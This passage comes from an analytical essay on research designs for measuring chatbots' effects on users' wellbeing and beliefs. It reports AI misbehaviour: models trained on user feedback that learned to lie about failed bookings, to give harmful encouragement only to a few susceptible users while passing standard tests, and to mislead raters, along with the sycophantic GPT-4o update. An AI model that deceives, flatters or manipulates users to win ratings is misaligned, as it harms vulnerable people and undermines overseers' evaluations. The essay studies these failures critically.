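Fang and colleagues also report that, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice were significantly less lonely and less dependent at the end than people who typed. People given personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own.

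Most of these findings are probably weaker than they appear. The regression table gives 981 observations, but its degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated) are 4,896. That fits 4,905 rows of data, or five for each person. If the analysis counted everyone five times, its standard errors are too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

With larger standard errors, heavier use is still significantly linked to all four outcomes, but most of the differences between voice and text, and between topics, are no longer statistically significant. In a second model from the same paper, which does account for repeated answers from the same person, time spent is significantly related to every outcome, while neither the kind of chatbot nor the topic is significantly related to any. The trial's most robust finding is therefore about how much people used the chatbot,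 which the researchers did not assign.

Even the findings about usage don't fit together simply. Phang and colleagues report that people who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and that longer use went with a decline in socialising (−0.22). Yet people who socialised less at the start tended to gain a little, with a correlation of −0.07 between starting level and change, although the first two findings might suggest they would lose the most. Regression to the mean may explain this, and correlations this weak leave room for many exceptions.

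#### The cues may describe the person

Participants who were lonelier before the trial showed more affective cues in their conversations, and those who socialised more showed fewer. The cues may therefore mostly identify people who were already lonely.

This makes it easy to mistake a sign of how people already feel for a forecast of how they will feel. Suppose a lonely man seeks comfort from the chatbot in the first week and is just as lonely in the fourth. Across many such people, comfort-seeking would predict later loneliness very well, even if the conversations had no effect and nobody's loneliness had changed. Any test of prediction therefore has to control for how people felt at the start. In this trial, the starting loneliness score was by far the best predictor of the final one. Together with age, gender, condition and time spent, it accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation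 in final loneliness.

#### The missing analysis

Fang and colleagues report that participants also rated their emotional state before and after each day's conversation, though Phang and colleagues mention only a rating afterwards. If both ratings exist, the trial recorded how each person's mood changed over each conversation, as well as how they were doing after a month.

Neither paper reports whether the first predicted the second. The researchers could still check, because the trial produced 31,857 conversations, about 32 per person, and participants consented to having their text analyzed. The researchers could use the same data to test whether changes in wording predict the week-four outcomes as accurately as changes in reported mood do.

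The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to an answer. Warmer models improved mood more in the short term but brought no lasting benefit for the group as a whole. This result leaves open whether the people whose mood rose most did better than others in their group.

### Companion apps over weeks and months

General chatbots may be a poor place to look for lasting attachment, because most people use them for practical tasks. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, totaling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

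The share of people who count as companionship users depends heavily on the definition. Only 11.8 per cent of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51 per cent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Among those who donated their chats, 92.9 per cent had at least one session that a language model classified as companionship. That threshold is easy to meet, because there were about 20 sessions per donor. Many of the companionship sessions were also roleplay, and people who tell romantic stories are not necessarily looking for romance.

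People who gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot reported lower well-being than others, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. In general, though, more intensive use went with *higher* well-being, so a developer who looked only at total usage would see a reassuring pattern and miss the less happy group. Zhang and colleagues measured well-being only once, so their results fit both the idea that companionship use makes people unhappy and the idea that unhappy people look for companionship. There is some support for the second idea, since people with smaller social networks were more likely to use the service for companionship.

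*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and contacted them about a year later for a second measurement. The researchers conclude that sustained companionship use predicts lower well-being, and that reduced contact with people accounts for the link. The study ran far longer than any of the trials, which gave friendships time to fade.

Only 439 people, or 37 per cent, answered the second survey. To adjust for this, the researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who returned together with how they were doing. It can account for unmeasured reasons for leaving that also affect well-being, such as growing unhappiness, but only under strong assumptions about how those unmeasured influences are distributed. To be dependable, it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but not their well-being, which is hard to find. Among those who returned,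 108 had given up chatbots. The researchers sensibly counted their use as zero instead of dropping them, and leaving them out gave similar results.

Two surveys a year apart cannot show the order of changes that happened between them. A user might have withdrawn from friends in March and turned to the chatbot in June, or the reverse. Linking donated chats to repeated surveys would help show which came first, because the conversations are dated.

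#### Trials with a comparison group

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play games for three weeks and found no significant overall effect on their social lives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial and reports 183 participants. A trial with about 90 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so this one could easily have missed a smaller effect.

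Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked participants about their habits and found that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika, the companion chatbot. Frequent return visits may therefore not be evidence of emotional attachment. Without the games group, continued use of Replika might have looked like a sign that people had bonded with it.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) measured attachment more often. People who already used AI companions talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week for a month and rated how they saw it after each session. The chatbot had access to the earlier sessions. Weekly ratings can show in which week a bond begins to form, which a survey at the start and end of the month cannot. If participants also rated their mood before and after each session, researchers could check whether people who felt better after the first conversation were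 more attached to the chatbot by the fourth.

### How long a change of belief lasts

There is better evidence that changed beliefs can last. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued against the theory over three exchanges, answering the evidence each person had given. Their confidence fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop was still about as large two months later. Confidence changed very little in a comparison group who talked to the model about something else.

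In a later experiment, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that such conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. But belief changes can fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 British study of political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month.

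The two studies differ in many ways, so we can't be sure why one effect lasted better. It may be that people seldom hear a detailed rebuttal of a conspiracy theory they believe, and nobody around them disputes the rebuttal afterwards, whereas they regularly hear both sides on taxes or immigration. If so, the woman's new belief that her mother sided with her brother might fade after one friendly lunch, or harden if the family stops speaking.

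These experiments show that one conversation with a chatbot can durably influence what people believe. However, Costello and colleagues mostly observed a chatbot correcting people. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false. The result may not apply to a chatbot that flatters people into believing something untrue.

A lasting average change also doesn't show whether the change during a conversation predicts what a particular person will believe later. Suppose 100 people each lose 10 points of confidence during a chat. Two months later, 50 of them are back where they started and the other 50 are 20 points below where they started. The average loss is still 10 points, so the effect looks durable, but nobody could have used the change during the chat to predict whose confidence would stay lower. A company that wants to use classifiers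 to find individuals at risk needs evidence that changes during a chat predict each person's later beliefs. The average may be enough for comparing two versions of a model.

### Designing a test of prediction

To test whether changes in tone predict how people are doing later, a researcher could ask participants about their mood, loneliness and dependence before they use the chatbot. During the study, participants would rate their mood before and after conversations, and a classifier would score the opening and closing messages. The researcher would repeat the first questionnaire after four weeks and again after three months, then check whether the change in tone helps predict how participants are doing, after accounting for their initial answers.

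The analysis should also adjust for tone at the start of the conversation. People who begin very upset have the most room to improve, and they may also be the people struggling most a month later. Without this adjustment, larger improvements in tone could appear to predict worse outcomes even if the conversations helped.

The main difficulty is that the difference between two imprecise scores is even less precise than either score. *Reliability* measures this precision as the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people rather than error.

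Suppose the opening and closing scores each have a reliability of 0.7 and a variance of 1, so that error makes up 0.3 of each. Suppose also that the two scores correlate at 0.5, because people who sound unhappy at the start tend to sound fairly unhappy at the end. The variance of the change is then

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

Subtracting one score from the other removes much of what they have in common, which is mostly real. The errors are independent, so they add up to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Only the remaining 0.4 reflects real differences in how much people changed. In general, if r is the reliability of each score and c is the correlation between them,

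reliability of the change = (r − c) / (1 − c).

Error also hides part of any link with later well-being. If the true correlation between the change in tone and the later outcome is 0.2, and the questionnaire that measures the outcome has a reliability of 0.8, the researcher can expect to observe

0.2 × √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.11.

She needs about (2.8 / observed correlation)² people, roughly 610 here, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The table shows how quickly that number grows as the opening and closing scores become more alike.

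| Correlation between opening and closing | Reliability of the change | Expected observed correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 610 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 980 |
| 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1,700 |

The researcher needs 610 people to finish the study. If only 39 per cent do, as in the trial by Fang and colleagues, about 1,600 have to start. If the true correlation is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the researcher needs four times as many people.

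She has to estimate the reliability of 0.7 from data. She can separately score different messages from the same part of a conversation and measure how well the scores agree, adjusting for each score being based on fewer messages. This works better with six opening messages than with three. It is also better than running the classifier twice on the same messages, because the classifier would probably repeat its mistakes and make the agreement look better than it should.

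Using several conversations from each person is usually cheaper than recruiting more people. If the true change in a person's tone is similar each time, averaging five conversations raises the reliability of the measured change from 0.40 to 0.77. The expected correlation rises to 0.16, and the researcher needs only about 320 people. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a person may feel much better after one conversation and no better after the next.

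On these assumptions, the OpenAI and MIT trial is already large enough. Its 981 participants would give about a 94 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 even with one conversation each, and the trial has many from each. The roughly 400 platform users with both labels and survey answers would give only about a 62 per cent chance, and they were surveyed only once, so their later feelings couldn't be separated from earlier ones.

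The researcher should choose her main outcome before she sees the data. If she tested all 25 classifiers in OpenAI's first set against each of the trial's four outcomes, she would run 100 tests and could expect about five to be significant by chance. It also makes sense to analyze mood and dependence separately, because if a bigger rise in tone predicted both better mood and greater dependence, a combined well-being score might show no effect.

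A result close to zero would also be informative. With 610 people and an observed correlation of zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.08. After correction for measurement error, this interval rules out true correlations larger than about 0.14 in either direction. The change in tone would explain at most 2 per cent of the differences in how people felt a month later, and a developer would have little reason to use it as a warning sign for individual users.

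## Whether the assistant caused the change, and whether it learned to

Even if a change in tone predicted how people feel a month later, the assistant might not have caused either one. The woman who quarrelled with her brother may decide that he planned the insult because the chatbot told her so. But an aunt may also have called that afternoon with a story about him, or the woman may have half decided already and gone looking for someone to agree. Researchers have to rule out these other explanations before they can say that the assistant had any influence.

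If the assistant did cause the change, the next question is why it behaved that way. Taking users at their word is useful most of the time, so the woman's new certainty may be a side effect of ordinary help. Training may also have rewarded agreement because people like it. A narrower and more worrying possibility is that training rewarded the assistant for changing users in this way, because they then give better ratings. This could happen without any developer intending it, and the transcript could be the same in all three cases.

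### When the assistant changes first

The weakest design needs only logs. The researcher labels every message and checks whether users tend to sound happier after warm replies, adjusting for how happy they sounded before.

This works only if the labels capture everything that affects both the assistant's reply and the user's next message. Suppose the woman writes that her brother has just texted an apology. The assistant's reply will probably be warm and her next message happy, but the apology will have caused both.

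The Oxford group's early results from the 2026 pilot don't even show which behaviour came first. Besides the link between Claude's warmth and users' positivity, Anthropic lists three pairs of behaviours that occurred together: Claude refusing or disagreeing went with users pushing back, Claude being eccentric went with users becoming more intellectually engaged, and Claude simply helping went with users seeming satisfied. The group was still writing up the results when Anthropic announced them in August 2026, and no full paper appears to have been published yet.

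The assistant's warmth could affect users' mood, users' mood could affect the assistant's warmth, or a pleasant subject such as planning a wedding could produce both warmth and positivity. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues assigned warmth at random, and people felt slightly better straight after talking to the warmer versions. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models replied with significantly more empathy when researchers added an emotional state to users' messages, in all 49 combinations of model and emotion. The increase was largest for negative states such as sadness and distress, which on its own would make warm replies go with *unhappy* users. If Claude behaves the same way, something else must outweigh this effect in the Oxford data.

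Labelling errors could also create a link. If a conversation seems friendly overall, the model labelling it may rate both parties as warmer than they were. In the same pilot, the Stanford group tested each of its draft questions on ten WildChat conversations, and the model's labels initially matched human labels only 56 per cent of the time, according to *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). The rate for Oxford's questions may have been higher or lower.

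The design places little burden on users because nobody gets a different chatbot, and companies usually rely on their privacy policy instead of asking permission. Relying on the policy is easiest to defend when companies never link the labels to accounts, but without that link nobody can see how a person was doing a week later.

### Comparing users across a model release

When a company releases a new model, the assistant's behaviour changes on a known date for reasons unrelated to any one user's life. For METR's part of the pilot, Anthropic chose a sampling window spanning a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after. METR was studying coding, but the same approach would work for mood.

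A plain before-and-after comparison would still confuse the release with everything else that happened that week. The solution is to find users who kept the old model and subtract their change:

effect = (after − before, for users who got the new model) − (after − before, for the others).

Suppose users who got the new model sought emotional support in 4 per cent of their conversations before the release and 5 per cent after it. Among users who didn't get it, the share rose from 3 to 3.6 per cent. The estimated effect is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 percentage points, less than half the first group's rise. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their shares would have changed by the same amount without the release.

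The researcher can test whether the groups were already drifting apart by pretending that the release happened a month earlier and checking whether the formula still gives an effect. Even if it doesn't, a news story that reaches only one group could bias the result, as could lonely users who switch to the new model because they have heard that it is friendlier. To avoid the bias from switching, she should group people by the model they were offered, whichever one they used. A release also changes many things at once, so she may learn that the new version affected users without learning which part of it did.

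Nobody is treated differently for the sake of the study, so consent is less of a problem than in an experiment. But the researcher needs linked labels from the weeks before the release, when users may not have known there would be a study. If she asks for permission only afterwards, she will miss people who disliked the new model and left.

### Randomly assigning versions

The most reliable way to get comparable groups is to assign users to model versions at random. Companies already do this in A/B tests, where they give a candidate model to a small share of users and compare them with everyone else. To study influence, they would also have to keep each person on the same version for weeks, then ask about mood, beliefs and dependence.

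Random assignment rules out outside influences such as an aunt, a wedding or a news story as explanations for a difference between the groups, because they are about equally common in both. It doesn't fix a poorly chosen outcome measure, and the evidence is weaker if more people drop out of one group than the other. If both versions of the assistant make people equally dependent, the comparison will show no difference.

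Consent is hardest here, because telling people exactly what a study measures can change how they behave. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study over several sessions that randomly varied how much personal data a chatbot kept or could use, and asked participants whether they regretted what they had told it. One consent statement begins "I understand that I was randomly assigned to one of three conditions", and another says that the study concerns psychological closeness to the chatbot. The past tense suggests that participants saw these statements at the end. That can be fair if they first agreed to a general description and can withdraw their data once they know the rest, but users in a commercial A/B test often get neither the description nor the chance to withdraw.

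A company that suspects that its current model flatters people can reduce the ethical problem by giving a randomly chosen group a *less* flattering version. Nobody is then exposed to more of the suspected harm than they would have been anyway.

### Comparing a model before and after feedback training

The first three designs can show that an assistant changed people, but they provide little evidence about why it behaves as it does. To study that, a researcher needs a copy of the model from before the feedback training and another from after it. She should also have a third copy that received the same amount of training on something else, because any extra training can alter a model.

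University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind. The researchers trained chatbots to sound friendlier, using a process similar to that of many companies. They compared more than 400,000 answers from the original and friendlier versions and found that the friendlier ones made more mistakes. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, follow-up experiments showed that warmth itself caused the drop in accuracy, rather than another effect of the training. But the researchers chose warmth as the goal, so the study doesn't show that users' feedback would produce it.

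*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that. Using ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot replies in 2023, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on everyone's ratings together, and another that could also learn each person's individual tastes. Two years later, 530 of the same people talked to four versions without knowing which was which: the two trained copies, the model without this extra training, and one given a written description of the person. People preferred the two trained copies, both of which had become more sycophantic, more verbose and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user.

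The copy trained on pooled ratings differs from the original only in that training, so real people's ratings caused the change in behaviour. Meta had already tuned the original on its own preference data, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more. Sessions averaged 52 minutes and each person talked to all the models, so the experiment can't show how any one model affects people over time. Participants gave informed consent, including to the linking of their old and new data.

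Other work suggests feedback isn't the only source of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the earlier evidence mostly observational and says it doesn't cleanly separate causes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines several training stages, including the one in which a model imitates good answers, in three families of open models. A developer who compared a model only before and after all the stages could blame the wrong one.

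A common test, telling a model that its answer is wrong and seeing whether it gives in, can also mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this test mixes up how hard the remark pushes the model with how strongly the model preferred its first answer. Suppose the remark pushes with a strength of 1 both before and after training, but the model's preference for its first answer grows from 0.5 to 2. The model gave in before training and doesn't afterward, even though the remark affects it just as much. Such training changes the model's preference for its first answer far more than it changes the effect of the remark, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed.

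None of these comparisons shows that training rewarded a change *in the user*. Researchers could test that by training two copies of a model on the same conversations, one with ratings from the users and the other with ratings from outsiders who read the transcripts. The outsiders have not taken the advice or grown attached to the chatbot, so those effects can't raise their ratings. If the first copy then changed new users more than the second, the extra influence would probably have come from the users' feedback. Nobody seems to have done this. The test on new users would need informed volunteers, because it would be wrong to release a model suspected of manipulation to the public just to find out.

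Outsiders can't yet do this work on a commercial assistant. The groups in the 2026 pilot received summaries of conversations but no training records. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees about the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, but no access to customer data. So even if METR can learn what Anthropic rewarded, it can't check what happened to users.

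### Models that learned to target a few users

The best-known demonstration that feedback can teach a model manipulation is a 2024 study by Williams and colleagues. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters talk to simulated users, played by other language models, which rated each reply good or bad. They then trained the model on its best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. Before this training, the model had already been trained to be safe and behaved well in nearly all of the simulated conversations.

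In one of the four kinds of conversation, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. In another, they asked for help with a booking that then failed. Users could not see the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The model also became more willing to agree with extreme political views.

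The fourth kind comes closest to rewarding a change in the user. People asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they did, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, and their later ratings tended to be higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. The reward depended on changing what the person did, whereas users in the therapy conversations had wanted encouragement from the start. This is the strongest evidence for learned influence that Williams and colleagues provide, but it comes from their least realistic setup, which they call unrealistic.

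They then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from the background information it received about them, and it gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, that background hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared without such hints.

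Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly did not detect the change. With 2 per cent of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original. Adding ordinary safety training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking conversations, the model stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

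The behaviour also appeared in larger models from another family, Gemma 2. In a separate study at about the same time, Wen and colleagues found that feedback training can lead models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. PRISM-X has since shown, using real people's ratings, that sycophancy increases, but this is very different from singling out vulnerable users. The study's personalised copy of the model could in principle learn to flatter only the people who reward flattery, so the released data may be a good place to look for such targeting. No published study appears to have tested whether a deployed assistant has learned to target susceptible users.

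Simulated users may also be unreliable for estimating how often this would happen. When Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, it reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual participants' judgments poorly, and its conversations developed differently from the participants' own.

### What an average hides

If the scores of 2 per cent of users fall by 0.5 on Anthropic's sentiment scale and nobody else's change, the average falls by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The table uses invented figures to show what a developer might see when comparing versions.

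| Version | Fall by 0.5 | Rise by 0.5 | No change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 20% | 70% | +0.050 |
| New, with 2% more users falling | 12% | 20% | 68% | +0.040 |
| New, with 3% more users rising as well | 12% | 23% | 65% | +0.055 |

In the last row, the new version looks like an improvement, but for every three extra people who leave more cheerful, two extra people leave less cheerful. The second group may be the one that most needed help.

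A developer would need about 11,800 users on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop in the second row from the averages. Comparing the *share* of users who fall, 10 against 12 per cent, takes only about 3,800 per version. It also works in the last row, where the averages differ in the wrong direction.

Studying a group with more susceptible users helps much more. If the developer can pick out in advance a group in which 20 per cent of people are susceptible, instead of 2, the average in that group falls by 0.1 and about 150 users on each version are enough. But she has to know whom to pick, and a list of users who seem lonely or easily led is extremely sensitive data. The model may also have learned to respond to a cue that she hasn't thought of.

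### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version tried to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, including ones to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and it did not publish a comparison with the same update without the ratings reward. So the episode is consistent with feedback training having caused the flattery, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the ratings reward.

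Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had responded well.

An A/B test is one of the stronger designs in this section, but OpenAI's test measured ratings, preferences and usage. Someone the chatbot has just made angrier may well press thumbs up, and Sharma and colleagues later found higher approval in conversations that could distort users' beliefs or judgments. The test may have accurately measured whether people liked the new version. In its first statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves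 over time.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

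The rollback also gave OpenAI a chance to compare the same people before, during and after that weekend, with users of its other models as controls. A change that disappeared along with the update was probably just a response to the assistant's manner. A change that outlasted it, such as a user still seeking reassurance far more often in late May than before, could be a lasting influence. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such an analysis, and a few days may have been too short to produce much lasting change.

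### When sentiment becomes the target

Tracking users' sentiment as well as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have helped OpenAI once. But if a developer trains models on sentiment, or releases whichever version scores best on it, a high score no longer shows that people are doing well.

Suppose an assistant can answer the woman in two ways. With a frank reply, average closing sentiment is 0, and 60 per cent of people feel better a week later. With a reply that takes the person's side, closing sentiment rises to +0.2, but only 40 per cent feel better a week later. Training on closing sentiment will favour the second reply. The company can then truthfully report that users leave happier than before, even though fewer of them feel better a week later.

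Optimising a model for sentiment also exploits the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier counts polite thanks as happiness, a model can raise its score by ending each reply in a way that invites thanks. Before training, such replies were a source of random error that affected all versions about equally, but training makes them more common because they raise the score.

Choosing between finished models raises a milder form of the same problem. If ten models are equally good and chance typically shifts each one's measured average by 0.01, the top scorer will look about 0.015 better than the typical model. Measuring the top scorer again on new conversations corrects this overestimate. Remeasuring doesn't help if the model scored well by exploiting the classifier, because the model will do the same in the new conversations.

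A model can be trained to raise sentiment without anyone intending it. People who sign off happily are probably more likely to press thumbs up, so a model trained on thumbs ratings is partly trained on sentiment. A rise in sentiment is then poor evidence that the training improved the model. Newer methods bring the user's reactions into training more directly. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built simulated users that produce private thoughts and a rating after each of the assistant's replies. Training on those ratings worked as well as using a separate model as judge, with less than half the computation. A developer who trained an assistant this way would need evidence beyond simulated reactions to tell whether the assistant was good for real people.

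Training on a measured behaviour can still be worthwhile. Anthropic found that Claude was often sycophantic about relationships and added training data on relationship guidance. The sycophancy rate in that area was half as high in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. It also fell in other areas, which suggests that the model hadn't only memorised the right answers about relationships. Sycophancy is a better target than sentiment because it is something the assistant does, so a model can't lower it just by making users more cheerful. But the model could learn to flatter in ways the classifier doesn't recognise, so people who haven't seen the classifier's labels should check a sample.

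A developer who wants to keep an independent measure has to leave it out of both training and release decisions. One option is to survey a random sample of consenting users some weeks after their conversations and give the answers to a team that doesn't choose the rewards. The developer can act on bad results once or twice without much harm, but if it keeps adjusting the model until the answers improve, it will need a new set of questions.
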